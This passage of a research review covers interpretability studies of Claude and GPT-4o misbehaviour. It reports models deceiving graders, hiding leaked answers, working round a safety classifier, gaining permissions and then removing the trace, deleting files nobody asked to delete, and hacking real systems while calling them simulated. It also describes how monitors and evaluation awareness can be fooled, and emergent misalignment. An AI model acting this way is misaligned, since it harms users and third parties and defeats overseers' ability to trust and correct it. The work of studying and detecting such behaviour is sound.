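Opus 4.5 also did worse on tests of sycophancy and of deceiving users when the researchers suppressed some of the vectors. But suppressing other vectors improved its scores, and random features sometimes changed the scores by as much, so these results provide little evidence about awareness.

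For Opus 4.6, the vector with the clearest effect came from contrasting an AI under test in a simulated conversation with an AI having a conversation. Suppressing this vector made Opus 4.6 misbehave more often overall than an unsteered Opus 4.5, but no more often than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. With its awareness of being tested suppressed, the early version of Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than an unsteered Opus 4.6. It became slightly more deceptive on average, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

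The table does not show whether the effect of awareness grew or shrank from one model to the next, because both the steering and the audit scenarios changed. For Opus 4.5, the researchers steered only at the middle layer, with a strength of 0.25 times the typical size of an activation there. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, they steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, and nobody knows how the two settings compare.

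Cooperation with misuse is the most consistent effect in the later models. This matters to developers because people ask deployed models for harmful help every day, whereas few models will ever encounter a situation in which an executive who plans to replace them is having an affair. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic again reports that evaluation awareness has only modest effects on behaviour, but it considers the trend worth watching.

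### Why misbehaviour might rise

If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, the model may have been behaving well because it knew about the test. But the steering might also have weakened its ability to recognise harm, or damaged it more generally. The model will behave worse in deployment if it behaves well only for tests, but it may be fine there if the misbehaviour came from steering damage.

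Random vectors are the main control for general damage. In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots they caused no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that size was not enough to cause it. In the Opus 4.5 audits, random features had similar but weaker effects than the meaningful ones, and Anthropic accepts that some of the rise in misbehaviour probably came from steering itself. A random direction may also disturb a model less than a meaningful one. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the researchers made their control vectors from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. These controls have a meaning, but it is unrelated to the tests.

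A steered model should also still be able to do unrelated work. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored about the same on multiple-choice biology questions with and without steering. This rules out severe damage, but steering might still weaken some of the judgement a model needs in a long task. Anthropic noted that the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion at all, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggested, as one possible explanation, that steering had made the model's reasoning worse.

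It is harder to tell whether steering weakened the model's recognition of harm. Anthropic thinks the Sonnet 4.5 vectors are unlikely to contain ethical concepts, because the pairs of prompts used for them don't mention good or bad behaviour. But a vector can affect the recognition of harm without containing such concepts. The "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of the two directions with the broadest effects in the Sonnet 4.5 audits, and noticing suspicious content helps a model recognise scams as well as tests. If suppressing the feature makes the model too trusting, the model will help with more harmful requests, even if its good behaviour never depended on knowing it was being tested.

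Anthropic raises the same possibility for Opus 4.6. Checking for signs of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in deployment as well as in evaluations. In that case, the steered model behaves worse than the one customers use, and the experiment overestimates the danger. Suppression mainly increased cooperation with misuse, which fits this explanation well, but also fits a model that is stricter with harmful requests when it classifies them as tests.

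One of the Sonnet 4.5 transcripts suggests that the steered model could still recognise when it was breaking a rule. An audit gave the model user data marked "Do Not Use" and an incentive to train on it. Without steering, the model left the data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy". However, this is a single transcript that Anthropic chose as an illustration.

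A more direct check would be to ask the steered model whether each request is harmful, separately from asking it to help. If it identifies harmful requests as accurately as before but agrees to more of them, a failure to recognise harm can't explain the increase. If its accuracy falls, that probably explains part of the increase.

The choice of vectors matters here too. One of the three used for Mythos Preview came from the contrast between agents that behave differently when observed and agents that don't. This vector probably represents deception as well as being watched, so its effects are harder to attribute to awareness than those of a vector made from neutral prompts.

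Researchers can avoid the side effects of steering by studying how a model's behaviour varies without it. Anthropic ran the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and measured four of the awareness features. Among the replies that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. The features could also have been tracking suspicion of wrongdoing as well as suspicion of a test.

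Even if awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour, the model isn't necessarily scheming, meaning hiding its real goals until it is safe to act on them. Anthropic suggests that awareness might remind the model of its ethical principles. It is also unclear whether recognising a test is enough to improve behaviour, or whether the model has to write down that it is being tested. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, the model tended to misbehave more when it talked less about testing, but that would happen in either case.

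### When suppression changes nothing

Trying to suppress the model's awareness of being tested often had no effect on misbehaviour. This could mean that the model behaves well whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It could also mean that the model was still aware of the test, that misbehaviour was too rare to detect, or that the test used the wrong scenario.

The researchers checked the first of these possibilities in the Opus 4.6 blackmail test. Steering almost eliminated the model's statements that it was in a test. It also substantially reduced the unstated awareness that the activation oracle detected, though that awareness remained fairly common. The blackmail rate stayed near zero, which shows that Opus 4.6 can behave well without saying it is in a test. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it had no suspicion at all. As the calculation above shows,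 the oracle may exaggerate how much awareness was left.

Small tests can miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 prompts without misbehaving (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and about a 22% chance with 50 prompts. That rate would be very serious in a product that handles millions of conversations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one commenter argues that awareness of being tested can't be the main reason for the model's good results, because some tests give it too little context to tell them from real use. Another commenter points out that a scheming model would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely, so good behaviour in tests like these is not strong evidence against scheming.

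The biology questions tested for a different problem, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by deliberately giving wrong answers. If Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 had been doing this because it recognised a test, suppressing that awareness should have raised its score. The researchers also suppressed directions related to refusal, in case the models were avoiding subjects they considered dangerous. Neither change had a significant effect, which is evidence that the models were not hiding what they knew on those two sets of questions. Both sets are separate from the formal tests Anthropic uses to decide whether a model is dangerous.

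Suppression also can't make an unrealistic test realistic. A steered model may no longer represent the scenario as a test, but it still reads the same implausible emails. Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and that developers need more realistic tests. By the time it published the Opus 4.5 card, the company no longer treated its blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios as its main evidence on this kind of misbehaviour.

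OpenAI and Apollo Research studied the same problem through models' written reasoning in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also more often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Studying written reasoning avoids the side effects of steering, but it can't reveal awareness that a model doesn't write down.

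Observing a model in real use, one of OpenAI's three approaches to measuring alignment, largely avoids the problem because there is no test for the model to recognise. But a developer needs to know whether a model would sabotage research before it has a real opportunity to do so.

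## Investigating misbehaviour in training runs, tests and real incidents

A transcript shows what a model did, but often not why. In one test during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model called the tool, reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately. It might have been deceiving the user about the tool, or just trusting its own arithmetic.

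Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the model's activations across the transcript. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to 491 afterwards. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch at that point but had not planned to deceive.

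They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, these features contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. The graph therefore supports the researchers' account of where the answer came from, but it doesn't test their claim about intent, which still depends on where the NLA mentioned deception.

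In most investigations, something flags a transcript, investigators read the activations and form a hypothesis, then test it by another method, such as steering the model or changing its prompt.

### Following a hypothesis to the training data

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. According to the NLA descriptions, the model had fixated on the idea, based on slight cues, that the user was not a native English speaker. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but that word was probably not the cause. The descriptions mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

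They then looked at five transcripts in which the model switched languages, each time to a different one. In all five, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from whatever clues it could find. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. The result is strong because anyone with access to the data can confirm it without trusting the NLA. Retraining without those examples would test whether they caused the switching.

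Hypotheses about a model's motives are harder to check. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA descriptions described this line as an attempt to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

To study this kind of reasoning under controlled conditions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description made odd answers more common. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.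 The experiment shows that an NLA can detect unwritten reasoning about rewards, but it does not show that the NLA's account of the macro episode is right.

### Searching training runs

NLAs are too expensive for searching a whole training run. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features instead:

1. An automated system found features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers added others that they had noticed in earlier investigations.
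2. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value reached the top 1% for a reference set of transcripts.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character.
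5. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

Each feature's threshold is set to flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 100 independent features, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a flag alone is very weak evidence and the method depends heavily on the later steps.

In one episode this search found, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked through the file system for files about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model could not complete a task with its browser tools, so it found a way to run commands outside them. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

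In a third episode, the task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. Emptying the files worked, so training would reward it. Anthropic worries that rewarding a model for ignoring a restriction it represents as moral could make it more likely to ignore others.

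Anyone reading these transcripts could have seen what the model did. The features mainly helped the researchers find the episodes. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used the feature activations as a training signal. This was Anthropic's first search of this kind on such a scale, and the company expects most of the problems are not unique to Mythos Preview. The published episodes are selected examples, so they can't show what share of bad episodes the search would catch.

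### Why Mythos Preview took destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes did serious damage while trying to be helpful, such as deleting files nobody had asked them to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. Anthropic found real cases in its staff's use of Claude Code, cut each transcript off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to take the action when it deliberated in writing first.

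The researchers then steered the model with emotion vectors, made as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments, and with similar vectors for character traits. Anthropic gives the effect sizes only in a chart, so the figures below are approximate readings of that chart from *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card.

| Vector | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
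| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | About 4 points more |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | About 5–6 points fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | About 5–6 points fewer |

Each figure compares steering towards the vector with steering away from it. If the two directions have equal and opposite effects, steering towards positive emotions adds about 2 percentage points to the unsteered rate. That would double an unsteered rate of 2% but hardly change one of 50%.

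Anthropic had not expected positive emotions to make the model more destructive. It suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative emotions make it stop and think, somewhat as people ruminate when they feel bad. Even without steering, positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think, while negative-emotion and careful-trait vectors were less active. So the steering result was not just a side effect of pushing the activations to unusual values.

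In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" had eliminated blackmail. The two results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that a developer can't assume making a model calmer will make it safer. Calm might improve a model's behaviour when it is under threat, while a little worry might help when it is about to delete somebody's files.

Another experiment examined an episode in which the model searched for credentials it lacked while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering against this feature reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered searching and worked on the task by ordinary means. Steering towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

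Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. On this account, weak steering activates the idea of the action, and strong steering also triggers refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, which fits this explanation. But even the closest three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. That is well above what two random directions would usually give, but less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of these emotion vectors (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

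A developer who sees such a feature active during misbehaviour therefore can't tell whether it makes the action more or less likely. Suppressing the feature might remove what would have made the model refuse.

The researchers had less success explaining how post-training changed the model. When they had the pretrained and finished models continue the same flagged transcripts, the finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but was modestly less deceptive and destructive. They could not attribute these changes to particular features, partly because the same feature often had different effects at different stages of training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour worked better and found examples that had directly reinforced it.

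### Whether an active guilt feature shows that the model knew

The guilt feature's label might be wrong, and the feature might have been responding to something other than wrongdoing in the file-deletion episode, so its activity does not establish that Mythos Preview knew it was doing something wrong. Developers could test this by rerunning the episode with a note that emptying the files is fine. If the feature were just as active, it would probably not be tracking a violation.

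Even an accurate feature label doesn't show that the model judged an action to be wrong, because a model can represent that an action breaks a rule without making that judgement. In one Claude Code session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then immediately planned to get around it by leaving the setting out and adding a comment that told the user to switch it on at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the comment, though the text mentioned none of them.

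The verbaliser's descriptions presented the request as legitimate and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call", whereas the features alone could suggest that the model knowingly deceived the classifier. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. The descriptions could also be wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

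When Anthropic investigated the model's search for credentials, it found signs that the model represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. Features for persisting after failure and for finding a reward were also active, so the company speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

The evidence that a model knows it is misbehaving is much stronger when the model also acts to hide something. In another session, Mythos Preview had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that value without saying how it got it, and deliberately widened the margin of error, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

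No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so the initial breach was probably unintentional, which would be hard to tell from the transcript alone. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active as the model chose the margin. The concealment is already clear from the transcript, since the model had little other reason to make an exact answer look less exact. However, the verbaliser seems to have got the leaked value wrong. Its output described the model as knowing that the true value was 0.917, while *Section 4b* gives the leaked value as about 0.859.

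Internal evidence is more useful when the model's text offers an innocent explanation. In a second cover-up, Mythos Preview used a configuration file to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the change to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the plausible reason that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. But a "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the removal, and the verbaliser described it as "cleanup to avoid detection". To test whether the model was trying to hide the change, researchers could suppress the concealment features and see whether it still removed the change. If it did, the innocent explanation would be more believable.

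Anthropic found such cover-ups only in a few rare cases, all in earlier versions of the model. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it makes the more general claim that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that its internals suggest it is aware they are "transgressive". The claim about awareness is reasonable if it means that the model represents the boundary it is crossing. It would take more evidence to show that the model also believes it should not cross that boundary.

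### What Claude believed during the 2026 incidents

The difference between representing a fact and believing it became important after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The models had to find secret information on a fictional target's machines. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

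At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that everything it reached was part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

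The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model mostly called the internet a simulation, even as evidence against this accumulated. There are at least two possible explanations. The model might have known that the internet was real but written that it was simulated, or its reasoning might have been so biased towards finishing the task that it misread the evidence. The misbehaviour is serious either way, but better monitoring of written reasoning would do little to address the first possibility.

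Anthropic tested the model's judgement by showing each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the tool outputs to be from real systems, so the model could recognise the evidence when it was shown alone. But during the incident, it had clearly recognised that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue. When they strengthened the evidence just before the model committed to its plan, it said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the test environment as often as before, in about 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

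The model's answers to questions were no more consistent. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that the answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

Anthropic then looked for signs that the model's activations didn't match its words. Besides NLAs, it used a template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. A high score for "perhaps", for example, means the model is in a state that often precedes that word, even if it writes something else. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model that had caused another of the incidents, and looked for signs of rationalisation in their answers.

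| Model and sign | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: T-lens shows doubt while the model calls the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5: NLA indicates "this is real" while the model calls the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5: NLA indicates rationalisation in an answer | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
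| Research model: NLA indicates rationalisation in an answer | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable sign in answers where the model stopped |

Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not reflect its internal state. The T-lens difference is small. The NLA result in the second row is harder to dismiss, because the researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation. But the activations could contain information that the systems looked real even if the model had concluded that they weren't. The fresh copies show that most of the outputs did look real. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description mentioned a "real" payment page, which could mean a page that worked properly, whether or not it was in a simulation.

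Anthropic points out that the signs of rationalisation could also have an innocent explanation. A model that argues for continuing is building a justification, so an NLA that describes it as doing so may only be describing the text. The comparison for the research model doesn't rule this out, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing. The comparison may also have been very small. If it used only the 15 answers to the same question in which the model did not continue, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no sign even if the true rate were the same (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48). A better comparison would be a real simulation, in which the argument for continuing is correct. If the NLA labelled that argument a rationalisation too, the label would not be evidence about the model's honesty.

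For the research model, the NLA consistently showed signs of rationalisation at one point in the original transcript, when the model had established that its internet access was real but kept finding reasons to carry on. Otherwise, Anthropic found no hidden belief that the environment was real. The model eventually recognised that a company it was attacking was real, and stopped. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, each up to ten actions long. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

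Anthropic's account of the third incident is based on written reasoning, follow-up questions and edited transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. Adding more evidence that the company was real had no effect. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user reduced it to zero. These experiments showed what drove the model more clearly than the internal analysis did in the other two cases. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them.

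All these methods require running the model. The outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun its decisions in this way or compute its activations. Anthropic tested its own models in a simplified simulation of that attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs.

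In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. That test deliberately gave the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September assessment leaves this incident for a separate study but includes a new simulated test of the behaviours seen in it.

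### Changes in training and testing

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early versions of tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for accepting that. Staff found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and tests at the time showed only a slight decline in its alignment, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave the tasks out.

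In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it on more tasks of this kind. The resulting model scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). This suggests the extra training helps, but the company has not found a single root cause of the problem.

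One possible contributor is that much of a model's training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or program was simulated. It was right in those cases, but a model that gets used to this may mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the tasks involved.

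It has also added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests, including hacking exercises with no permitted solution. In 150 runs of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results may not predict their behaviour on the real internet.

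These changes came from behavioural tests and a review of the training, with little contribution from the internal analysis. But the incident revealed a weakness in monitoring that internal methods might help fix. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%.

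## Tracing misalignment to the data that caused it

A developer that finds the training examples behind a fault can remove them before training the next model. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic's researchers could guess what to search for because the faulty examples resembled the behaviour. Some training examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause, as in emergent misalignment, which OpenAI has studied in detail.

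### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how GPT-4o changed after training on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asks for ten quick ways to get money, GPT-4o normally starts with freelance work. After the training, it started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

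In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how general the effect is. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. A second model graded the replies and counted them as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

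A model told to answer wrongly wrote the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuned model might have been copying something about that model. Reinforcement learning rules this out, because the model being trained writes its own answers and receives only a score. The researchers trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or called itself "AntiGPT". The researchers concluded that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

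### Model diffing on GPT-4o

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed. Wang and colleagues first trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They used the pretrained version of the model, because they expected the concepts that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then took four steps:

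1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, leaving out the system prompt.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They confirmed that steering against these features made the misaligned models behave better.
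4. They read the web pages and chat logs that activated the ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect had ranked tenth in step 2. On web pages, it responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot who laughs about firing on a crowd. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction, and one responds to long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

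This suggests how narrow training can have broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people. If fine-tuning then rewards bad car advice, it can easily improve the score by strengthening a character who would give such advice. The same character would also give harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

Wang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They found that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's negative results, which were about detecting a concept the researchers had already chosen, whereas Wang and colleagues had not thought to look for sarcasm.

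### How well the toxic persona feature controls and predicts misalignment

Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering against it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The feature also doesn't account for every kind of fault. Steering towards it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering towards one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Steering towards any single feature didn't reproduce the mix of faults seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

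The basic result holds in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made between 17% and 35% of their answers misaligned. They compared each model with a copy trained on good advice on the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a well-behaved copy with one jailbreak feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, a larger share than fine-tuning did.

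That was by far the strongest feature. Only about 20% of the features the researchers picked as promising caused any misalignment, so a suspicious description is a weak guide to what a feature does. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of most-changed features. On average, the random features caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2–5% for the chosen ones, so the misalignment isn't just a side effect of steering.

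The toxic persona feature perfectly separated OpenAI's misaligned models from its well-behaved ones, but the researchers had chosen the feature partly because it became more active in nine of the misaligned ones. A better test was a copy of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it than in a copy trained without cheating. Other tests showed that the cheating model was also more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

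When researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activation rose substantially once 5% of the data (300 of 6,000 examples) was bad. The model's answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. OpenAI proposes using such features as an early-warning system during training.

Such a system would miss faults that work differently. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers, even good ones, it sometimes became incoherent, and the grader called some of its answers misaligned. The toxic persona feature was hardly active in those models. The researchers think this is a separate problem, since they found almost no misalignment once they excluded the incoherent models.

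### Latent attribution

The researchers tested only the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, so they would have missed any lower-ranked feature, however strong its effect. One of the ten features that steered GPT-4o most strongly ranked only 573rd. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activation changed and how well it steered the model. For example, fine-tuning on car advice presumably strengthens features for engines and brakes, but these don't cause misaligned behavior such as recommending bank robbery.

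Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore rank features by an estimate of their effect on the answer, which they call attribution. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.) The direct way to measure a feature's effect would be to set it to its average value, run the model again and see how much less likely the answer becomes. With about 2 million features, this would take 2 million runs for each answer. They approximate it with

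δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at some token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer would change if the activation changed slightly. A lower loss means a more likely answer. The researchers compute g once and use it for every feature.

A feature gets a high attribution only if it is unusually active and also makes the answer more likely. To remove effects that all answers share, they compute δ for a misaligned and a harmless answer to the same prompt and subtract the second from the first. Here are two invented features in a model trained on bad car advice:

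| Feature | Activation above average | g · d for the misaligned answer | g · d for the harmless answer | Difference in δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair | 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Villain | 2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 1.0 − (−0.6) = 1.6 |

If both features were at their average activation before fine-tuning, ranking them by change in activation would put the car repair feature first. Attribution puts the villain feature first because the car repair feature makes both answers more likely by the same amount.

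The approximation assumes that the gradient stays about the same as the feature moves back to its average. If a feature is so strong that reducing it slightly would make no difference, the gradient is close to zero and the method underestimates the feature's effect.

The researchers tried the method on a model trained to give wrong health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. The researchers expect this advantage to grow after broader training, which changes many unrelated features. Attribution also doesn't require an earlier version of the model for comparison. But the developer must already know about the behaviour and have examples of it.

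The same feature ranked first in both models. It responds to heated political argument and makes words such as "outrage" and "screaming" more likely. Steering other, well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A model pushed into violent rhetoric would probably fail many tests, so the steering results alone don't show that the two faults have a common cause. The attribution results are better evidence of a common cause because they come from answers the faulty models gave without steering.

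### Reactivating the helpful assistant

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) repeats the GPT-4o analysis with the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour respond to explanations, practical advice or the answers in question-and-answer text.

The feature whose activation fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the most effective at restoring good behaviour. It is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. When the researchers steered the misaligned models towards this feature, misalignment and incoherence both fell below 1% in all of them. Every other feature that restored good behaviour also made the models less coherent.

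Steering the original model away from the assistant features often did little to misalign it, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature could both misalign the original model and realign a misaligned one. OpenAI infers that toxic persona features drive misalignment while assistant features protect against it. This would explain the difference, since removing a protection does little harm if nothing is pushing the model to misbehave. The inference also fits the Assistant Axis experiments, in which keeping open-weight models close to their assistant persona made jailbreaks less effective.

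But steering towards the assistant feature also makes answers more neutral and practical in tone, and the change in tone alone could lower the misalignment score on open-ended questions about ruling the world. A stricter test would check whether the steered models still give the wrong car or health advice they learned in fine-tuning.

### Realignment by benign fine-tuning

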